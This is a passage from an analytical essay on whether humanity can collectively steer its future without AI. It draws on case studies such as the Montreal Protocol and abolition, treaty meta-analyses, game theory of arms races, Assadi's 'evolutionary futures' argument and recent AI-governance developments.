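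The ozone layer is recovering slowly. Every state has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites a 2022 assessment that expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Single years are a poor guide to this recovery. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring (NOAA, 2026) because of an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole. It would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

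The negotiators also made a mistake when they exempted chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, assuming that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the typical figure at 3.6 per cent. They estimate that without further measures, the leaks could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

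### The abolition of slavery

For most of recorded history, people condemned cruel masters and sometimes freed individual slaves, but hardly anyone campaigned to end slavery itself. Today no state permits slavery by law.

The argument against slavery spread from small groups. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against it in 1688, but Quakers in the region took most of a century to bar their members from owning slaves. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a committee in London to end the British slave trade. One of them, Thomas Clarkson, toured the ports to question sailors and collect shackles and thumbscrews as evidence. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published his life story in 1789. In 1792 nearly 400,000 people signed petitions to Parliament. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed a law against slavery in most of the empire,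 which freed about 800,000 people. Parliament paid the freed people nothing and their former owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending.

Elsewhere, force played a large part in ending slavery and the slave trade. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791 and eventually founded Haiti. France abolished slavery in 1794, after the uprising had broken it in Saint-Domingue, and Napoleon restored it in other French colonies in 1802. In the United States, about four million people became free through a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. British warships entered Brazilian harbours in 1850 to seize slave ships, and Brazil soon suppressed its slave trade, though it kept slavery until 1888.

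Abolition therefore only partly meets the four conditions. People debated slavery widely in Britain and the northern United States, but enslaved people, who had the most at stake, could rarely take part except by revolt or escape. Nations made their judgements separately, some under force, and reached a shared one only later, with the League of Nations' Slavery Convention of 1926 and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Practice still does not fully match the law. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 50 million people were in forced labour or forced marriage in 2021.

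The historian Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that slavery had helped finance British industry, but that by the time of abolition the Caribbean plantations were in decline and industrial capitalists no longer needed them. In his view, humanitarians could win because powerful interests had changed sides. If Williams was right, the campaigners' arguments do little to explain why they won.

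Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantations were not in decline. The Caribbean's share of British trade was as high just before 1807 as it had ever been, and Parliament abolished the slave trade while it was still growing. Other historians have defended parts of Williams's case. David Beck Ryden argues that planters were producing more sugar than they could sell when Parliament acted. But Britain then spent heavily on suppressing other countries' slave trades, which a temporary glut doesn't easily explain. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the effort cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years, and that some 5,000 Britons died in it.

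National interest may have determined when the campaign against the slave trade could win, without being the reason for the campaign. In 1806 the abolitionists got a law through Parliament that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. They presented it as a way to hurt France in wartime, although they wanted it for other reasons. The law ended a large part of the trade before Parliament voted on the moral question.

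Scholars also disagree about whether abolition would have come anyway. Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that British abolitionism owed much to the loss of the American colonies, after which Britons were eager to prove themselves morally better than American slaveholders. The philosopher William MacAskill uses Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that slavery could have survived into modern times. Industrial economies can use forced labour, as Nazi Germany did. In 1944 it had more than seven million foreign workers, most of them brought there by force.

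Those who think abolition was more or less inevitable can point to its timing. Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780, Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, and France abolished slavery in 1794. Similar decisions within fifteen years suggest a common cause, such as Enlightenment ideas or the growth of wage labour. But the decisions were not independent, because campaigners in these countries exchanged letters and read one another's pamphlets.

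If economic change made abolition inevitable, it would have happened without the argument over slavery, so it doesn't show that reflection changed humanity's course. If abolition depended on that argument, reflection did change humanity's course, but humanity could easily have kept slavery. *The Choice Transition* lists abolition among deliberate efforts to shape the world and gives abolitionists only part of the credit. Neither the number of people behind such efforts nor their competence seems to explain well which ones succeeded.

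### Disease, weapons and new biology

In 1959 the World Health Assembly, in which governments direct the World Health Organization, voted to eradicate smallpox, but the campaign lacked money. In 1966 the assembly approved a larger budget by only two votes. Smallpox was still killing about two million people a year in 1967. Health workers traced outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the work during the Cold War. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977. The intensified campaign cost about 300 million dollars.

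Smallpox was well suited to eradication. The virus infected only humans, its rash made cases easy to find, and one cheap vaccination protected people for years. Hardly anyone had an interest in keeping the disease. Governments still had to agree, pay and carry on for more than a decade, but the case provides little evidence about what happens when acting on shared reflection would require sacrifices from powerful groups.

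Germ weapons were a harder test, because any state that gave them up had to worry about those that didn't. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. Nearly 190 states have joined. The Soviet Union was among the first, but it then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

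The convention has no inspectors to catch such a breach. It is also unclear how much of the other parties' restraint is due to the convention. The United States had already renounced germ weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders thought them of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons. Governments reached a shared judgement and most of them probably kept to it, but they had no way to stop a powerful state that cheated.

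Human cloning became a practical question in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Many countries banned reproductive cloning within a few years. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a declaration against human cloning in 2005, but it was not binding, and governments were split over cloning embryos for research. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, partly because cloning is technically difficult (Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts) and few people want to be cloned.

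Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways that later generations can inherit, has more appeal because it might prevent disease. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from edited embryos. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Despite this restraint, some people still want to go ahead. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding for research on heritable editing.

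A more recent warning concerns mirror bacteria. Many molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image versions, like left and right gloves, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one version. Scientists might eventually make a bacterium entirely from the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody make them. Some of the 38, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had hoped to build mirror cells themselves but gave up the plan. Researchers, funders and officials discussed the issue at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025.

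The scientists thought that mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, so reflection began before anyone had a product to defend. That makes restraint easier, but it also means it is too early to say whether the restraint will last. Some chemists worry that broad limits would hamper useful work on mirror-image molecules, which might lead to longer-lasting drugs. The case is also weaker evidence of what humanity can do without AI, because by 2024 any of the people involved could have been using language models.

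### Climate change

Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, and in the Paris Agreement of 2015 they promised to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C. Yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by about two-thirds since 1990, to roughly 38 billion tonnes in 2025 by the Global Carbon Project's estimate. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected about 2.8 °C of warming this century under existing policies, and 2.3 to 2.5 °C if governments kept all their emissions pledges.

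Thousands of scientists have reviewed the evidence on climate change for governments since 1988, and most people in most countries want more action. Governments also reached a collective judgement in Paris, so too little reflection is not the obvious explanation for why they haven't done more. But each sets its own target, and no one can punish a government that misses it or leaves the agreement. The United States gave notice of its withdrawal in January 2025 (Zaelke, 2026, *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*).

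The contrast with ozone supports the sceptics. Fairly few firms made CFCs, whereas fossil fuels provide about four-fifths of the world's energy. Governments changed course when it was cheap but mostly put it off when it was expensive.

Governments have made some progress on climate change, though. When they adopted the Paris Agreement, existing policies were projected to lead to 3 to 3.5 °C of warming. Solar panels became about 90 per cent cheaper during the 2010s, after Germany, China and other countries had subsidised them for years. Dugoua found a similar pattern with CFC substitutes, where a modest early commitment led to inventions that made larger commitments affordable. She suggests that small but binding agreements might work for climate change too. The Paris targets are not binding in that way, and carbon dioxide accumulates while governments wait for costs to fall.

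### What treaties usually achieve

Ozone and climate can't both be typical. A more systematic answer comes from a 2022 meta-analysis, a study that statistically combines the results of earlier ones, by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman describes how the team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. About 82 of these gave enough detail for the meta-analysis, which covered 53 treaties, according to an interview in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

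Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable effect overall for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Some treaties may have done harm. Studies linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, possibly because repressive governments gained prestige by signing it and faced few consequences for violating it.

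Of the design choices the team examined, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, seemed able to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Effects also looked larger when measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman therefore think the negotiations may change behaviour more than the legal obligations do.

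That last finding is mildly encouraging for anyone who believes in shared reflection, because governments exchange reasons when they negotiate. The main result is not encouraging, since treaties work best in trade, where members can profit directly from keeping their promises and can retaliate against those who don't.

The method limits what one can conclude. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and sulphur emissions, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate is from zero relative to its uncertainty. It does not measure how much good a treaty did, and a small effect in a very large study can score higher than a large effect in a small one. An average near zero can also hide a few great successes. A treaty that every country joins, like the Montreal Protocol, is hard to evaluate because no countries are left for comparison.

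Narrower studies can reach different conclusions. *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* examines three treaties on air pollution. It compares each country that joined with a composite of other countries whose emissions had followed a similar path before the treaty. Ten years later, according to a summary from the London School of Economics, members' emissions were lower than their composites' by 22 per cent for sulphur dioxide, 18 per cent for nitrogen oxides and 20 per cent for volatile organic compounds. Game theorists had often predicted that such agreements would fail without enforcement. The method cannot fully rule out that members were about to cut emissions anyway, but it is better than simply comparing them with all other countries.

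Weak enforcement is also a poor argument for needing AI. The Montreal negotiators included trade restrictions in their treaty, and trade agreements have long allowed retaliation. If most treaties fail because they lack such measures, governments could write treaties that include them. Anyone who argues that humanity can't choose its course without AI would have to explain why states could never agree to enforcement on the issues that matter most.

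### How far the cases reach

The protection of the ozone layer and the eradication of smallpox are easy examples to find of people changing course through reflection, because successes become famous. The World Health Organization also set out to eradicate malaria, in 1955, but gave up the worldwide goal in 1969. In 1928 governments signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and eleven years later the Second World War began. Even a complete list of attempts would leave out changes that people never judged collectively, such as the rise of agriculture. Successes can also be overlooked, since a danger that people avoid early may leave little for historians to write about.

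| Case | Shared reflection | Collective judgement | Power to act on it | Ability to revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Wide, led by scientists | Treaty that every state ratified | Strong, with trade restrictions | Strong, several amendments |
| Slavery | Wide in some countries, mostly closed to the enslaved | National laws, a shared declaration much later | Strong, partly through war | France reversed its decision in 1802 and again in 1848 |
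| Smallpox | Mostly doctors and officials | Votes of governments | Strong | Eradication is meant to be permanent |
| Germ weapons | Mostly governments | Treaty | Weak against secret breaches | Regular reviews, little change |
| Cloning and gene editing | Scientists, ethicists, parliaments | Many national laws, no worldwide ban | Fairly strong so far | Parliaments can change their laws |
| Mirror bacteria | Mostly scientists | Expert warning | Untested | Open |
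| Climate | Very wide | Treaty with self-chosen targets | Weak | New pledges every five years |

One genuine counterexample is enough to refute the claim that unaided humanity can never act on shared reflection, no matter how the example was found. Ozone is a counterexample unless the treaty merely followed the market, which Dugoua's evidence makes unlikely. Selection bias matters far more when we estimate how often humanity succeeds. The meta-analysis is a better guide for that, but it too covers only treaties that someone chose to study, 53 out of more than 250,000.

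Someone who answers no can accept the ozone case but reply that it concerned one group of chemicals, not humanity's whole course. HFCs illustrate the difference, because they helped protect the ozone layer but added to global warming. To choose a whole course, people would have to weigh such side effects across energy, weapons, medicine and much else at the same time, which they have never come close to doing.

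An ordinary adult can choose her course without planning her whole life at once, as long as she can usually notice and correct a wrong turn. Humanity has sometimes managed this, one issue at a time, but its record on treaties makes it hard to say that it usually does.

Shared reflection can also take too long. Britain banned the slave trade 119 years after the Germantown protest, and countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper on ozone. If a new technology became dangerous within two or three years, a response as fast as the Montreal Protocol would still come too late, unless the warning came as early as it did for mirror bacteria.

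## Would competition between states and firms prevent it?

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions protected firms that complied, but most rivalries between states and firms lack this protection. A state or firm that holds back for the common good may lose to one that doesn't, and the others then have to copy the winner. This is probably the strongest structural argument that humanity cannot choose its course, because it holds even if people are wise and well informed.

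### Why both sides build

Suppose two rival countries could each build a new kind of weapon. Each would most like to be the only one with it and least like to be the only one without it. Both would prefer neither having it to both having it. The table gives illustrative scores for how each country ranks the outcomes, with higher numbers better.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
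| **A builds** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true of B. So both build and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. More discussion would not solve it, because the two governments already agree that an arms race is worse for both but have no power to act on that judgement.

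A penalty can change the result. If someone could reliably deduct 2 points from a country for building, A would get 2 by building while B held back, and −1 by building alongside B. Holding back would then be better for A in both cases.

Repeated interaction can also lead countries to hold back, even if nobody can impose fines. Suppose each country holds back until the other builds, and from then on always builds. Neither gains by building first as long as the chance of another round is always at least one in three. But each country has to be able to see what the other has done, and no single victory can end the contest, because the winner would then have no retaliation to fear.

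### Futures that nobody chooses

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi asks whether such pressures could decide humanity's entire future. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen, though such a future need not be bad. A society that lets bakers compete because it wants cheap bread doesn't count, because it has chosen competition for a purpose. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied doesn't count either.

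In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explains that the test of whether humanity chose its future is what people would have chosen beforehand. The timing matters because competition can change what people want. If digital minds one day did most of the world's work, and their owners could copy and edit them, the owners would mostly copy the minds that cared most about work. After many rounds of copying, the population might be content with a world that nobody at the start would have wanted.

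Assadi's main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and suffered more disease than foragers. The scientist Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose it.

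Assadi admits that nobody left a first-hand account of the change, so we can only guess what people thought of it at the time. But even if farming turned out better for most of them, Stone Age foragers had no way to decide together whether to take it up. We can therefore learn little from the example about people who have telephones, treaties and international courts.

Assadi's standard is easier to meet than autonomy, because even a handful of rulers who set the world's direction would prevent an evolutionary future. Humanity is therefore at least as likely to fail to become autonomous as it is to have an evolutionary future.

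### Three ways out

Assadi describes three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent states or other actors, and a strong advantage for defence over attack.

A world government could ban practices that win wars or markets but that almost nobody wants. Assadi sees some reason to expect one, since the largest political units have grown from bands to superpowers. States might gradually hand over power, a new ideology might unite them, or one country might conquer the rest. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 to about 15 per cent. A similar leap by a country that already had 15 per cent could give it nearly the whole world economy.

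But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did might not last. It might also be a tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who feared that a global totalitarian state could be very stable, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

Strong coordination would let states or firms restrain themselves together without a common ruler. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon's account of why even rational states go to war when a bargain would leave both better off. One obstacle to a bargain is private information. The United States, for example, might be unable to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack without showing an enemy how to destroy them.

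The other obstacle is commitment. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could give that country 60 per cent of the disputed territory and skip the fighting. But the territory would make the country stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more. Assadi mentions one remedy that needs no new technology. Countries that sign a treaty could deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they cheat.

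If defence were much easier than attack, communities could ignore their rivals and live as they liked. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean were able to keep hunting and gathering while farmers took over the continents, perhaps because early farmers had no ships that could reach them. Some futurists expect the vast distances in space to offer similar protection one day. This would help each community choose its own course more than it would help humanity as a whole choose one, because the communities would be choosing separately.

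### A lower bound

If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three conditions are missing, then its probability is at least the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi doesn't argue for particular figures. As an illustration, chances of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 multiply to about 0.29. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. It would be lower if humanity might die out first. For example, a 10 per cent chance of that would reduce 0.29 to about 0.26.

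The assumption behind the bound is open to doubt. Assadi finds it difficult to see how else people could prevent an evolutionary future, but that doesn't prove there is no other way. Modest agreements on the few most dangerous practices, renewed as technology changes, might be enough. Someone who thinks competition would decide the future in only 80 per cent of the cases where all three conditions are missing would lower 0.29 to about 0.24.

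Pushing the bound below 5 per cent requires being more than 95 per cent sure that at least one of the conditions will hold. If the three chances of failure were equal, each would have to be below about 0.37. Someone who kept the chances of failure for coordination and defence at 0.6 and 0.7 would have to think a world government at least 88 per cent likely. Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future requires highly confident beliefs. That is true for anyone who relies on a single condition, but moderate confidence in all three would also be enough.

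Even a high bound would not show that humanity cannot become autonomous without AI. If the chance of failure were 29 per cent, success would still be more likely than failure. Assadi's argument also covers futures in which AI helps people to coordinate. To show that humanity needs AI, someone would have to show that all three conditions are almost certain to be missing without it.

### Selection by war and trade

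Allan Dafoe, who leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technology, contrary to the old saying that technology merely opens a door. If he is right, the pressure is very hard to escape. A few enthusiasts can build whatever they like, but they need money to spread it widely, and a society also has to survive competition with its neighbours. Wars are rare, but governments and firms adapt in advance because they can imagine losing.

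Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century. They brought gunmakers under central control and, according to Dafoe, paid them not to make guns until the skill died out. Historians doubt that the skill disappeared completely, but Japan did fall far behind Western military technology. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to open the country to trade, and said he would return with more ships. The shogunate fell within about fifteen years, and its successors set out to learn everything they could from the West.

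The case shows that a society can resist competitive pressure for two centuries, but also that outsiders can quickly end that resistance. Dafoe chose it for its clarity and concedes that most cases are messier. He adds that military competition has declined a lot in modern times, though claims that a country is falling behind an adversary still strongly influence politics.

Dafoe (2020) writes in *AI Governance* that developers who race each other are tempted to compromise on safety and on any other value, such as privacy or equality, that gets in the way of winning. Dafoe calls the long-term result "value erosion".

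Nick Bostrom adds that a few people could defeat the wishes of nearly everyone. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes today's world as semi-anarchic, by which he means three things:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
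- People and states have very diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Almost everyone would have wanted to prevent its use, but some people would have used it, and banning glass would hardly have worked. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes such devastation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough away from semi-anarchy. He leaves open whether it is true.

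If it is, humanity might need constant worldwide surveillance, which Bostrom thinks some inventions would require. People could hardly watch billions of others in real time without machines to sift the recordings, so this may be one of the better arguments for needing AI. But people under that much surveillance might find it hard to reflect without feeling intimidated. Simpler measures could handle some dangers. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody would need a synthesis machine at home.

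### A brief period of slack

People today do many things that give them no competitive advantage, such as having few children, restricting nuclear power and spending money on art. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this freedom is temporary. In *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that people can make such choices because income has recently grown faster than population. That growth must slow down, because if income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000, and our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Some small religious communities already have many more children than their neighbours, and Hanson expects such groups to multiply until most people live near subsistence again, unless someone prevents it.

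Assadi finds this reasonable but recommends a paper that disputes whether population growth has to speed up in the long run. Assadi adds that competition may also return if technology stops improving. Technology now changes so fast that no way of life has time to drive out the others before conditions change again.

Hanson's argument about limits to growth concerns the very distant future. Even if it is correct, people may have centuries to build institutions that restrain competition. Hanson suggests that a few coordination choices in this period could permanently change the options open to later generations.

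Hanson has since come to worry about too little competition. *Our Big Oops*, on Overcoming Bias, argues that cultures stay healthy through variation and selection. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and those that went wrong soon gave way to others through war, famine or disease. Today a single elite culture dominates and changes quickly, and cultures rarely die. Hanson expects them to drift into habits that don't sustain them, and he sees falling birth rates as the clearest sign.

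In *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a dilemma in which competition determines humanity's course if it stays divided, but its choices don't last if it unites. He used to think that joint choices would require a world government. He now thinks that elites around the world already share a culture, talk to one another and align their countries' policies, but that the shared culture that makes this possible will decay and others will replace it. In an exchange published by Cato Unbound, Hanson held that only very broad and strong coordination could stop selection altogether, and that anything less would only change the environment in which selection operates.

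Humanity can be autonomous without stopping all selection, as long as it can usually notice unwanted results and correct them. These results include cultural decay, which people could discuss and respond to like any other problem. But Hanson thinks the remedies would be costly and hard to bring about, and few people share his worry.

### Fishers who made their own rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people can manage a shared resource themselves without ruining it. Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have kept common land from overuse for centuries without relying on the state, and Ostrom found many other groups that made and enforced their own rules. Her findings refuted the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that people will ruin a shared resource unless the state manages it or divides it into private property.

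*Local Level Management and the Commons Problem* (Berkes, 1986) describes a fishing community in Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, which then had about 100 fishers and 45 small boats. As more people fished there, they crowded the best places and set their nets so close together that they cut off one another's catch. In the 1970s they agreed to limit licences and divide the water into numbered sites, far enough apart that the nets didn't interfere. Each licensed fisher drew a site by lot and moved to the next one every day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves.

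The payoff table therefore doesn't describe every shared problem. Kaivanto (2018) shows with game theory that a lottery of this kind can be self-enforcing, because nobody gains by leaving their assigned site as long as the others go to theirs. This depends on the size and spacing of the sites and on the fishing gear. A fisher in Alanya who took someone else's site would probably find its rightful user already there, but a country that secretly builds a weapon may face no such obstacle.

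Size also matters. Two other Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, failed to agree on effective rules and became badly overcrowded. The Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas* reports that illegal and unreported fishing is a serious problem on the high seas, which no country controls, but that ideas like Ostrom's have helped to improve fisheries management in recent decades. Ostrom showed that people can sometimes restrain competition without a ruler, as 100 neighbours did, but she did not show that nuclear powers can.

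Assadi argues more broadly that people's past failure to choose humanity's course is weak grounds for pessimism about what they can do now, because for most of history they lacked the technology to run a world government or coordinate across continents. This is a good reply to pessimists who cite agriculture. It also makes past successes less reassuring, because a treaty that worked for refrigerator gases may not work for a technology that gives its owner a decisive military lead.

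### Would AI remove the obstacle?

Competition meets the first half of the two-part test only if it would defeat every arrangement that humanity could make without AI. That is doubtful, because such arrangements include trade restrictions, deposits and inspections, which can all change the incentives of states and firms.

Those who think humanity cannot do this without AI can reply that states must first agree to these measures, and that each would prefer the others to accept limits while it stays free. This is a serious difficulty, but groups have overcome it before. In 1787 delegates from the American states, whose shared government could not collect taxes, drafted a constitution for one that could enforce its laws. Their example is hopeful for humanity but hardly typical, because the states shared a language and had recently fought a war together.

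AI would also have to remove the obstacle, and actors with AI assistance still face the same payoffs. If each country in the example had a brilliant AI adviser devoted to its interests, both advisers would recommend building. AI helps only if it changes the payoffs or what the actors can know and promise.

*The Choice Transition* suggests several ways AI could help rivals cooperate. AI systems could negotiate on behalf of many people and organisations, and bring them finished agreements to approve. Two sides could let AI agents bargain using secret information, then delete the agents so that the secrets didn't leak. AI inspectors could examine a weapons laboratory and report only whether it was complying with a treaty. Rivals might even jointly build a system with the power to carry out their agreement.

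But rivals would have to trust the machine. In 2015 a programming contest asked for software that appeared to check honestly whether an object was a nuclear warhead but secretly let fakes pass. Assadi recounts that the winning program altered how much data the check examined, so that an object with very little nuclear material could count as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.

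Some writers think that very advanced AI systems will coordinate almost perfectly because they can show one another their code. Assadi is not convinced, because if such systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may reveal about as much to them as our brains reveal to us.

AI could also make competition harsher. Companies whose owners and employees act on their consciences can survive today partly because their competitors' staff have consciences too. *The Choice Transition* warns that AI-run competitors might lack that restraint, and that a firm that cared about anything except efficiency and growth could then struggle to survive.

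With these illustrative figures, the lower bound depends heavily on which effect is stronger. If AI halved the chance that coordination fails, from 0.6 to 0.3, the lower bound would fall from 0.29 to about 0.15. If AI instead raised that chance to 0.8 and the chance of no defensive advantage from 0.7 to 0.9, the bound would rise to about 0.5.

Assadi describes another possibility, in which people give AI systems goals that the systems keep unchanged indefinitely. Such systems need not age or die, and people could reset them if their goals drifted. This would prevent an evolutionary future. But if later generations couldn't change the goals, humanity would have protected itself from competition by giving up its ability to revise its course.

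### Governing AI as a test

Efforts to govern AI are a current test of whether states and firms can restrain a race. In February 2025 about sixty countries, including China, endorsed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. Later that year the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for the world to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

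Two weeks before his call, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. We would expect this from the payoff table, since the promises required little of the signatories and several of the strongest competitors made none.

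Within one country, a government can restrict AI companies. A presidential order of June 2026 asked American AI companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their top models. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the United States now licenses AI models in practice, although the order says otherwise.

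A government can therefore stop a leading firm within days, even in a fierce race, so humans can still control competition between firms. But autonomy also requires that the public can examine the government's rules. That was hardly possible in early November, when the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

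This test is imperfect evidence about unaided humanity, because everyone involved could use language models. If anything, it counts slightly against the idea that AI removes the obstacle, since governments had more capable AI in 2026 than ever before and the largest powers still had not agreed on common limits. But those powers had not yet tried to use AI to verify or enforce a treaty between them. If the United States and China both accepted independent oversight by Guterres's deadline of November 2027, that would be strong evidence that rivals can restrain a race they badly want to win. Missing the deadline would be weaker evidence that they can't, since the Montreal Protocol took thirteen years.

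## Is the world too complex for people to steer?

Even if states and firms stopped competing, they could still fail to choose humanity's course, because doing so would take a great deal of knowledge about the long-run effects of different actions. Assadi sets this problem aside in a footnote, leaving open whether people could ever have that knowledge.

### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

In the 1940s many people thought that a central board of experts could run an economy better than markets. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek replied that such a board would never have the facts it needed. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper knows which steamers have empty space, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Statistics leave such facts out because statisticians have to ignore small differences to count things together.

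Prices get around the problem. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less of it or switch to something else, though hardly any of them know what caused the shortage. Hayek admired this system because nobody directs it. He told people who wanted "conscious direction" that society needed to use resources on a scale no single mind could control, and therefore had to do without conscious control.

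People can choose a course together without managing every detail, so Hayek's answer doesn't make all collective reflection a mistake. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments decided how much CFC production to allow, and firms worked out what to put in refrigerators instead. Prices could not have set the limit on CFCs, because nobody had to pay for damaging the ozone layer.

Jeffrey Friedman's *Power Without Knowledge* (2019) extends the doubt to almost everything governments do. As Gunn (2020) explains in *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory*, Friedman thinks solving a social problem requires knowing how widespread it is, what causes it, whether a remedy would work and what the remedy would cost. Most remedies work by changing what people do, so policymakers have to predict how people will interpret a new law, which is hard because people have picked up different ideas over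 their lives. In 2018, for example, the French government planned to raise fuel taxes, partly to cut emissions. Many drivers outside the big cities saw this as a sign of contempt from Paris, and after weeks of protest the government dropped the increase.

Friedman doubts that experts can escape the difficulty. The more they know, the more evidence they can find for what they already believe, and the more easily they can dismiss the rest. Voters' weakness is thinking that solutions are obvious and that only bad or weak politicians stand in the way.

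Friedman holds that nobody can know whether governments' future mistakes will outweigh the problems they solve, but he does not conclude that policy always fails. People who share schools and media share many ideas, and researchers can study how a particular population thinks. Friedman also hasn't shown how often policies fail because of differences in ideas rather than missing data or poor measurement. His argument is a good reason for modesty, but it doesn't show that people cannot steer.

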